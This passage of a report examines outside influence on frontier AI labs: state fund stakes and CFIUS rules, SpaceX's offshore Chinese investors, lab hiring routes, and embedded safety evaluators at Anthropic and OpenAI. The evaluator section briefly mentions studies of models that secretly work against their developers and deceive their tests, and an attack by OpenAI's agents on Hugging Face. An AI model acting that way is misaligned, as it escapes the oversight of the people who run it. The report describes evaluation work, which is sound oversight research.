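### Founder control at Google, Meta and SpaceX

Many technology founders want to keep control of their companies, as Anthropic's do. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. Founder control may not be the reason, because the most promising companies are also the ones that can get investors to accept it.

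Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has more than half at Meta with less than 15 percent of the stock. Their power, like Elon Musk's at SpaceX, comes from shares that carry ten votes each and are worth money, so a founder who sells or gives away enough of them eventually loses control. Class F does not tie votes to valuable shares in this way. It is closer to the arrangement at the software company Palantir, whose founders have a special class of shares that raises their votes to just under half. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* made the same comparison.

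Anthropic's founders have less power than Musk or Zuckerberg in other respects. They have to agree among themselves, and they elect only three of the seven directors, whereas Zuckerberg can replace Meta's entire board by himself. Unlike Musk, whom nobody else can dismiss, Dario Amodei could in principle be dismissed by a board majority chosen by Anthropic's trustees.

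## Foreign state funds, with SpaceX and defence contractors for comparison

Several sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, invested in Anthropic before its listing. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have put money into at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They want a profit like other investors, but the governments that own them also run armies and intelligence services, and some of those governments want AI industries of their own.

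### Which states own part of which lab

Abu Dhabi's MGX owns a stake in each of the three labs. The emirate's government conceived the fund in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The AI company G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched it in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported.

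| Investor | Lab | Main investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | 2024 funding round and 2025 staff share sale, sums unknown |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026, reportedly hundreds of millions of dollars; May 2026, sum unknown |
| MGX | xAI | December 2024, sum unknown |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025, sum unknown |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024, sum unknown |
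| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | September 2025, February and May 2026, over $4.5 billion in all |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | May 2026, sum unknown |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | February 2026, $3 billion |

The labs' announcements confirm many of the investors' names but not the terms. Anthropic (2025) listed GIC among the "significant investors" in its $13 billion round of September 2025. It described the Qatari fund the same way, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The announcement of the May 2026 round, which GIC also published, names GIC as a co-leader and MGX and Temasek as significant investors. Qatar's fund is not on that list, though it may have invested a smaller amount. xAI named both MGX and the Qatari fund when it announced its $6 billion round in December 2024.

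OpenAI's announcement of its 2024 round named no investors, so the evidence that MGX took part comes from press reports. Inc. Arabia reported that in 2025 MGX bought shares from current and former OpenAI staff in a $6.6 billion tender offer, alongside SoftBank, Thrive Capital and others. Like the buyers of FTX's Anthropic shares, MGX had little bargaining power to obtain special rights in that purchase.

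An investor can co-lead a funding round and still buy only a small stake. EnterpriseAM reported that MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 with several other investors. Two days before the announcement, MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). The round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so even $900 million would have bought less than 0.25 percent of the company.

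GIC (2026) announced that it had led Anthropic's February round with Coatue. Its holding was worth about $15 billion at the November offer price, more than three times what it had paid, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares, and it would carry about 1 percent of the general vote if all the shares are Class A. GIC plans to keep its stake. It has also backed a separate business that helps companies deploy Anthropic's Claude models, which gives it a commercial tie to the lab.

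Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced its $3 billion investment in xAI in the same month that SpaceX bought the lab. The fund also owns about 17 percent of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's Kingdom Holding, a listed Saudi company that is another xAI investor. EnterpriseAM reported that excitement over SpaceX's listing had lifted Kingdom Holding's shares to a ten-year high.

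### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic kept Saudi Arabia out of the FTX sale in 2024. In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

Amodei's main reason was that he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, pointed out that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing labs, had joined President Trump's Middle East tour that May, while Anthropic had not. A UAE state fund was also already backing OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project.

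Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepted that taking money from authoritarian regimes would enrich dictators. He wrote that keeping every bad person from benefiting was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

Amodei proposed to take only investments that were "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors would gain no leverage over the company. But he doubted this limit would hold completely. An investor who might pay for the next round has "soft power", because the company has a reason to keep it happy. He also worried that Anthropic might have to agree to other things to get the largest sums.

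He would have preferred all the labs to hold back. Each lab could gain an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments than its competitors, which he called a "race to the bottom". Without a common position, a lab that refused the money would fall behind those that took it.

Critics pointed to a 2024 essay in which Amodei wrote that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The memo is compatible with that essay only if shareholders' investment stays "purely financial" and does not help set those terms.

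About six weeks later, Anthropic announced that Qatar's fund had invested. Bloomberg described Gulf state money as a source of capital the company had previously ignored. That is true of new funding, but the Abu Dhabi firm ATIC had bought Anthropic shares from FTX's estate in 2024, and Anthropic's founders had not used their right to reject it.

Anthropic appears to have kept to the formal part of Amodei's limit, since none of its directors in October 2026 represented a state fund. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the funds received information rights, which investors who lead large rounds often get.

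The soft power Amodei described is harder to rule out. MGX invested in February 2026 and again in May, so between those rounds it was both a shareholder and a likely source of more money. The listing has weakened this pressure, because Anthropic can now sell shares to the public if a state fund won't invest more.

### A rule that looks through to a customer's owners

In the same week it announced Qatar's investment, Anthropic tightened its rules on who could buy its services. It already refused customers in China and some other places. Chinese companies had got around this through subsidiaries elsewhere, so Anthropic began to look at who owned a customer as well as where it operated.

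The rule covers any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not offer its products. This includes organisations more than 50 percent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies based in those places. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also feared that they would use its models to train their own. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) described the change as extending existing restrictions to these companies' overseas operations.

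Anthropic's announcement plainly covers a Singaporean company with a 60 percent Chinese parent. Suppose that company owns 60 percent of a German one. The Chinese parent's indirect stake in the German company is only 36 percent, but it could probably control both companies because there is a majority stake at each step. The announcement does not explain how to count such a chain, though its wording about control suggests that Anthropic would refuse the German company too.

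The rule applies to customers, not investors, and the two can do different kinds of harm. A customer can use the models, while a small shareholder may get only a share of the profits. Still, Anthropic's argument that a government can pressure the companies it controls applies at least as well to a fund that a government owns outright.

The rule may also have had a commercial reason. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises Anthropic's warning to investors that the US government might stop it from serving customers with links to China. A lab that has already turned most of these customers away has less to lose from such a ban.

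### When the US government reviews a small stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block a deal or undo one that has already closed.

The committee can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, even if the investor never uses it. A stake of 10 percent or less does not count as control if the investor holds it purely as a passive investment.

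Since 2020 the committee has also been able to review smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For these stakes, the investor's rights matter and the percentage does not. The committee can step in if the investor gets any one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone for either
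- a part in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

Financial accounts do not count as technical information, so the committee normally could not review a state fund's purchase of 1 percent of such a business if the fund received only quarterly accounts. It could review the deal if the fund could also send an observer to board meetings. It could even review a 0.1 percent stake if the investor could read the company's unpublished training methods.

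Some frontier AI labs may not belong in any of the three categories. Critical technology mostly means technology under export controls. The Commerce Department issued controls on the most advanced models in January 2025 and announced in May that it was withdrawing them. A lab might instead qualify because its users type in health or financial details.

Most investors can choose whether to notify the committee. A state fund must notify it if the fund is buying at least 25 percent of the votes in one of these businesses and its government owns at least 49 percent of the fund. Some investors must also notify it if the business makes technology that could not be exported to them without US authorisation. The committee can look into deals that nobody reported, and officials regularly ask companies to add up all their investment from Chinese investors, experts told ProPublica.

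The known state stakes in AI labs are far below 25 percent. The law keeps the committee's cases confidential, so the public does not know whether it examined any of these stakes.

### How Chinese money reached SpaceX

SpaceX had to manage foreign shareholders for years before it bought xAI. It builds spy satellites for the US government, so Chinese owners could embarrass it or cause it more serious problems. Much of what outsiders know about its approach comes from a Delaware lawsuit, *Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited v. Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P.* The judge's ruling after a three-day trial, Laster (2025), describes a system that relied mainly on personal trust.

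SpaceX had the right to buy any shares a shareholder wanted to sell, so it could block an unwelcome buyer. But once a fund was a shareholder, SpaceX had no legal power over who invested in the fund. It therefore worked with a few middlemen it trusted. One was Iqbaljit Kahlon, who charged most investors in the fund at issue 2 percent a year and 20 percent of any profit. He did not usually tell SpaceX who his investors were, and SpaceX did not require him to.

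SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, testified that the company had no formal policy on money from hostile countries, only preferences that "kind of feel like a policy". He said he asked fund managers to avoid Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean owners. Kahlon testified that SpaceX found Chinese investors acceptable if they invested through companies in places such as Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands.

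In November 2021 Leo Group, a Chinese manufacturer listed in Shenzhen, put $50 million into one of Kahlon's funds. The stock exchange required Leo to announce the investment, and Leo had negotiated the wording with Kahlon in advance. The announcement got a lot of attention in China, and SpaceX's head of government affairs noticed it three days later.

Johnsen told Kahlon that the fund could not buy SpaceX shares while Leo Group was in it. He worried that competitors would use the headlines against SpaceX when bidding for government contracts. He also raised the possibility of a CFIUS review, although Kahlon had legal advice that an indirect stake of this size would not trigger one. Kahlon did not correct him. He let Johnsen think that Leo Group had sought publicity, and removed it from the fund within days.

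Judge Laster found that Kahlon had not been candid with Leo Group, but awarded it only nominal damages and ruled against it on everything else. In July 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the main findings but reversed an award of $15.83 million for Leo Group's legal costs, according to Mealey's *Delaware High Court Reverses Nearly $16M Attorney Fee Award In Investment Dispute* (2026).

Kahlon is an imperfect witness to what SpaceX allowed, because Laster found that he had failed to preserve messages and had given SpaceX a false account of the Leo Group affair. Nobody asked Johnsen about offshore routes in the public part of his testimony. But Kahlon's records support his claim that Chinese money had got into SpaceX before. A list of his investors that ProPublica obtained in June 2026 includes at least a dozen with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, who invested between $800,000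 and $40 million each from 2018 to 2021. According to ProPublica, Kahlon had also testified that some Chinese investors held SpaceX shares directly.

The list included David Su, whose company invested $15 million in a SpaceX fund. He co-founded a Beijing venture capital firm that had backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors. His firm said he was a Singaporean citizen and had received no private information about SpaceX. A lawyer for Kahlon's firm said that few if any of the investors were citizens of Russia or China, and that the investors had received only the funds' financial reports.

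Kahlon had offered more than that while raising money. His 2021 pitch to Leo Group promised quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and interviews with Johnsen. Nobody has shown that an investor on the list received any of this. If one did, much of it would have been business information, which might be useful to a competitor without meeting CFIUS's test for technical information.

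ProPublica asked 13 lawyers and other experts about the offshore arrangement, and 12 could think of no purpose for it except to hide Chinese ownership. SpaceX may only have wanted to avoid political trouble over legal investments. Senators Warren and Kim raised the matter with the Defense Department.

When SpaceX went public in June 2026, it barred investors in China and Hong Kong from buying shares in the offering. By then it had owned xAI for several months, so any of the earlier Chinese investors who had kept their stakes also owned a small part of a frontier AI lab.

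### What defence contractors with foreign owners must do

US rules for defence contractors leave much less to personal trust. A company needs a security clearance of its own before it can do classified work. It must declare its foreign ties to the government, including shareholders with 5 percent or more, foreign directors, foreign loans and income from abroad. If a foreign owner could gain access to secrets or disrupt the work, the Defense Department's security agency requires a remedy, which comes in four main grades depending on how much power the owner has.

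The mildest measure is a board resolution, for companies whose foreign shareholders have too few votes to choose a director and no other right to a board seat. The directors must identify those shareholders and their holdings, certify that the shareholders will not have access to classified information, and confirm this every year.

If a foreign shareholder is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, the company signs a security control agreement. The shareholder can keep its director, but the company must add at least one outside director to help oversee security. Each outside director must be an American citizen with a security clearance and no earlier ties to the company or the shareholder.

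A foreign parent that controls the company needs a special security agreement. The parent can still put its own people on the board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The company may also need special government permission to see the most sensitive secrets, such as top secret material, unless its owner comes from one of a few close allies. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms maker, works under such an agreement.

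The strictest remedy is a proxy agreement, in which the foreign owner hands its votes to at least three cleared American citizens whom the government has approved. They run the company independently of the owner, who still gets the profits and keeps a say over a few large matters, such as selling the company, merging it or closing it down. A voting trust works in nearly the same way, except that the trustees also become the legal owners of the shares. Because the owner keeps so little power, the company can usually work with classified information at any level.

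Companies under the stricter agreements also have to control everyday contact with the foreign parent, because an owner with no votes could still learn a good deal from informal conversations. They need approval for many visits, keep records of them, and monitor emails and calls.

### Which of these tools would suit an AI lab

A lab that wants a clearance for classified work has to follow the defence rules. For other purposes, most of the remedies are stronger than the known state stakes warrant. GIC's 1.4 percent stake in Anthropic is below the defence declaration's 5 percent threshold. A proxy board would make sense only if a state fund bought a large stake in a lab, which could happen at a smaller company short of money.

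Something like the board resolution would suit the labs better. Each year, a lab could disclose its state shareholders, the size of their stakes and any rights they have to receive information or attend board meetings. Its directors would certify that no such investor had seen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training methods. This would take little effort and settle questions that the labs' funding announcements leave open.

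A lab could also ask any fund that buys its shares to name the people behind it, using a rule like the one Anthropic applies to customers. SpaceX controlled its shareholder register carefully and still had owners it would not have wanted publicised. Anthropic's ban on special purpose vehicles addresses the same problem more crudely. Neither measure would help with MGX or GIC, whose owners are already publicly known.

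The voting remedies don't address the soft power Amodei described, because it comes from money the investor has not yet paid. A lab could ask a state fund to commit its whole investment at the start, which would leave the fund less to withhold later. The lab could also cap how much any one government provides across funding rounds, counting loans and data centres as well as shares. The defence declaration's questions about foreign loans and income are useful for the same reason. Records of meetings between a lab's leaders and its state investors would at least let the board check whether the conversations stayed "purely financial".

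The main objection to strict rules is that they would deprive labs of capital. This was a serious worry for Anthropic in July 2025. Its last funding round had valued it at $61.5 billion, and its competitors were planning to spend far more than that on data centres. If Anthropic had refused Gulf money and fallen behind, the same funds could have backed OpenAI and xAI, as MGX was already doing. The Gulf governments would have owned just as much of the industry, and Anthropic, the one lab that had hesitated to take their money, would have had less influence over it.

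Anthropic's later fundraising makes the objection look weaker. Its three rounds from September 2025 to May 2026 raised $108 billion, most of it apparently from private investors and companies. GIC's $4.5 billion was about 4 percent of that. The Gulf funds' total is unknown, but the one reported figure, for MGX in February, was less than $1 billion. In November, Anthropic raised more from the public and its business partners than Amodei had thought the whole Middle East might provide. SpaceX's offering was the largest ever at the time, even though it excluded China and Hong Kong.

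Those companies were among the most sought-after investments in the world, while a newer lab might have no investors to turn to except state funds. Disclosure and limits on access would still let it take their money, and would mainly deter investors who wanted secrecy or influence as well as a return. Applying the same rules to every American lab would also remove the disadvantage that Amodei complained of, since no lab could win a larger investment by offering a government more than its competitors did.

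## Getting in by being hired: referrals, fellowships and resident evaluators

People with no money to invest can still get into a lab by working there. They can apply for an advertised job or join through a referral from a current employee, a fellowship or a residency. Sometimes a lab hires most of a startup's staff at once. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also admitted researchers who work for someone else but see some of what employees see.

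### What the labs advertise for

The labs post their vacancies publicly. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, covers the jobs open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales and related work was the biggest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its share of open jobs had grown in a year from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

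OpenAI had 21 open jobs in chip development, about 3 percent of its total, so it was advertising roughly 700 jobs, perhaps 50 of them in research. These figures are a rough guide at best, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. They also leave out jobs that labs filled without advertising, where knowing someone would probably help most.

Slightly more than half of the sales jobs at both Anthropic and OpenAI were in the United States. Anthropic had more of the rest in Europe, and OpenAI had more in Asia and the Pacific. Neither was advertising sales jobs in China, the Middle East, Latin America or Africa, though xAI wanted someone in Dubai to sell to governments.

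The more specialised jobs varied with each lab's plans. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven in robotics, while Google DeepMind had nine in robotics. Anthropic was hiring people to build simulated environments for training its models. xAI advertised 27 jobs preparing human data for its models, work that the other labs mostly contract out or advertise less openly.

Someone who would take any job at OpenAI or Anthropic will find the most openings in sales. A salesperson may well hear about a new model before the public does, but is unlikely to learn how the lab trained it or have much say in whether to release it.

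### Fellowships and residencies

Anthropic's Fellows Program offers people who want to do safety research a way into the company. It began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, but now lasts four months and runs several times a year. Anthropic set a deadline of 26 April for the group that began on 20 July 2026, and it accepts applications for later groups at any time. The next group was due to start in late September or October, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

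The programme is open to people "regardless of previous experience", according to a listing for graduate students at the University of Chicago. Fellows receive $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or C$4,300 in Canada. At the US rate, a fellow earns about $65,000 over the four months and has a computing budget nearly as large. Anthropic selects fellows through references, technical tests and interviews. It does not appear to publish the number of applicants, so outsiders can't work out how hard it is to get in.

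Fellows mostly use public models and tools, so the programme gives them little of Anthropic's confidential information. But a mentor at Anthropic sees their work for four months and can recommend them afterwards.

More than 80 percent of one early group produced a research paper. Anthropic has also said that over 40 percent of its first group later joined the company full time. If that group was the planned size, only about four to seven people joined. Some of them might have been hired anyway, since Anthropic had already picked them as promising researchers.

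OpenAI runs a six-month residency for researchers and engineers from other fields, such as physics or neuroscience. Residents work on OpenAI's own projects, so they probably see much more than Anthropic's fellows do. OpenAI has advertised the pay at a little over $200,000 a year, about the same per week as Anthropic's fellowship. It does not appear to publish how many people apply or how many stay on.

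MATS, an independent training programme based in Berkeley and London, matches new AI safety researchers with experienced ones. In summer 2026, it planned to take 120 fellows and 100 mentors, including mentors from Anthropic's alignment team. Mentors help choose their own fellows, so an applicant can gain a contact inside a lab before applying for a job there. MATS reported that about 80 percent of its former participants work in AI safety. That figure includes people at nonprofits, universities and government institutes, so the share who joined a frontier lab must be lower.

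### Hiring a whole startup

A lab can also hire a startup's team without buying the startup. The lab pays to license the startup's technology and hires the founders and whichever staff it wants. The startup can use the fee to pay its investors, and it continues with the remaining staff.

Google made such a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, reportedly for $2.7 billion. Character.AI's chief executive, Noam Shazeer, became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion in a similar deal with the coding-tool company Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company a few days later. Most of Windsurf's staff had helped build what Google paid for but gained no access to Google through the deal.

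### How much an acquaintance helps

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends for finding a job. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear about the same vacancies, while acquaintances hear about different ones. The idea was hard to test, because people with many acquaintances may also be better at finding jobs for other reasons.

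LinkedIn, the professional networking site, could test this by experiment. It randomly varied the new contacts suggested by its "People You May Know" feature, so that some members saw more people they had only a weak link to. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*. The experiments covered more than 20 million people over five years, during which members made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

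The researchers looked at whether members later took jobs at companies where their new contacts worked. The most useful contacts were moderately weak ones, who shared some mutual contacts with the member but not many. When the researchers measured a tie by how often two people interacted, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties were more useful in industries that rely heavily on software, and strong ties in those that rely on it less.

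AI labs depend on software about as much as a company can, so acquaintances probably matter there too. Someone who spends a few months at MATS or goes to a research conference can make dozens of acquaintances of roughly the right kind. But the experiment could not show how contacts helped. Some may have recommended the member to a manager, and others may only have mentioned that their company was hiring.

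Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015) studied referrals in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, using personnel records from nine large companies in trucking, call centres and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, even though their measured skills were similar to other applicants'. Once hired, they were about as productive as other employees on most measures but substantially less likely to leave. Referred truck drivers had fewer accidents, and referred employees at the technology company produced more patents.

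A company would therefore have good reasons to prefer referred candidates even if its staff showed no favouritism towards friends. In trucking and call centres, where the researchers could estimate profits, referred workers were more profitable, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit. Few jobs in the study resembled research at an AI lab, so the benefit to a lab could be quite different in size.

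### A sixfold advantage without any favouritism

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a lab and 100 of them have a referral. The lab hires 20 people, eight of whom were referred. Referred candidates make up 10 percent of applicants and 40 percent of hires.

Eight of the 100 referred applicants got a job (8 percent), compared with 12 of the other 900 (about 1.3 percent), so a referred applicant was six times as likely to get in. The ratio would be the same if the lab had hired 200 people instead of 20, as long as referrals still made up 40 percent of hires.

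A lab could produce these numbers without favouritism, even if it hid every referral from the people making the decisions. Employees usually recommend people whose work they know. Suppose 40 of the 100 referred applicants were good enough for the job, compared with 60 of the other 900. If the lab picked a fifth of the qualified people by lottery, it would on average hire eight with a referral and 12 without.

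A colleague who refers someone may know things a test misses, such as whether the person finishes difficult projects or is good at finding mistakes. A lab that looks for favouritism by comparing applicants with the same test scores could therefore mistake honest information for bias. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) report three hiring experiments in an online market for freelance work. Referred workers performed better and stayed longer than their visible qualifications predicted. Pallais and Sands found no sign that these workers worked harder to protect the reputation of the person who had recommended them.

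Another test is to compare how referred employees and others perform in the same jobs after they are hired. If the referred employees did clearly worse, the lab was probably holding them to a lower standard. Burks and colleagues found no general sign of this at the companies they studied. No frontier lab appears to publish the share of its applicants or hires who were referred, or how those hires performed, so outsiders can't run either test on these labs.

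Even without favouritism, hiring can be hard on someone who knows nobody at a lab. An engineer in Nairobi may be as good as one in San Francisco but have no acquaintance at the lab to say so, and a busy recruiter may never read the application closely enough to notice.

### Whom employees recommend

People often recommend others like themselves. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018) tested this in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, using a recruitment drive for survey workers in Malawi. They asked some applicants to recommend a man, some a woman and some anyone they liked.

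Men who could recommend anyone recommended few women. Men who had to recommend a woman found qualified ones, so a lack of suitable acquaintances does not explain why the others recommended so few. Offering men more money if their candidate did well didn't change their choices. Women did not recommend enough highly qualified women to make up for the men's choices.

In *Missing Links*, Rubineau and Fernandez (2013) used a computer model of hiring by referral and found that differences in how employees make referrals can greatly increase the separation of groups into different jobs. In the model, employers could remove most or all of this effect with policies that changed how employees refer people, for example by getting more referrals from an underrepresented group.

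Referrals could reproduce a workforce's opinions as well as its mix of men and women. If Anthropic's early staff often recommended people they knew from effective altruist groups, the company would have hired many people with similar views about AI risk. This might help it take safety seriously but also leave fewer people to question the founders' assumptions. Its early investors and trustees came from overlapping social circles, but that is weak evidence about how it later hired thousands of engineers and salespeople.

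### METR's six people inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside testers usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can cause harm while a lab uses it internally, months before the public sees it, and its safety also depends on how well the lab monitors it. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, cited an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Apollo said the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

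On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

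Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic decides what belongs in each category, as EconoTimes pointed out, so what METR can publish depends a good deal on how Anthropic interprets its own rules.

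On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers could not check much of its reasoning.

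For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. That right was much broader than the list of categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have begun under older terms, so METR's next few reports will be a better test of whether Anthropic follows the narrower rule.

METR used its independence to disagree with Anthropic. In August, the company had published a report on the risks from its models, and METR reviewed the part about AI doing AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An employee with that opinion could have argued for it in a meeting, but would normally have had no right to publish it.

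Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges also argued that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

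The November review answers part of this criticism, since METR publicly disagreed with a company where its staff have friends, but it leaves the point about power unanswered. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR can publish a criticism and hope that Anthropic or the government acts on it.

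Accenture, Anthropic's other main embedded evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Under a partnership announced in September, the consulting firm's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture, though it also said that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team doing this work might not.

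### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators similar access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will study | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months, two public reports |
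| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

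Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave an unusually full account of the terms of its pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. These evaluators will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning, many records of past tests and some of the company's safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which requests OpenAI turns down.

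OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce can't publish anything about how internal-only models performed. This restriction is serious because the public can't test those models. The complete report will go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, so the committee may learn of a problem in an internal-only model that Transluce can't mention in public.

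Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

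This rule might well discourage an employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a problem, but it also protects OpenAI from having a rumour or one person's mistake appear in an official report. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal.

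Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, looks more like a contractor. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. According to a report cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may change more at OpenAI than the other three because it works directly with people who can act on its advice, but it is less useful to outsiders who want to know whether OpenAI is safe.

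All of these evaluators have less access than OpenAI's employees. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator without Slack access can check the records OpenAI hands over, but is unlikely to come across concerns that employees discussed among themselves and didn't think to mention.

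OpenAI has responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and it has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment for early 2027. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair, since Altman had promised employee-like access and one of the four assessors says outright that it did not receive this.

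More access would not solve every problem. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators need the right expertise and that their results are hard to compare if they use different methods. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Evaluators now depend on the permission of the companies they evaluate, but a law could give them a right to stay that the labs could not withdraw.

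## Staff who move between labs, compared with the early chip industry

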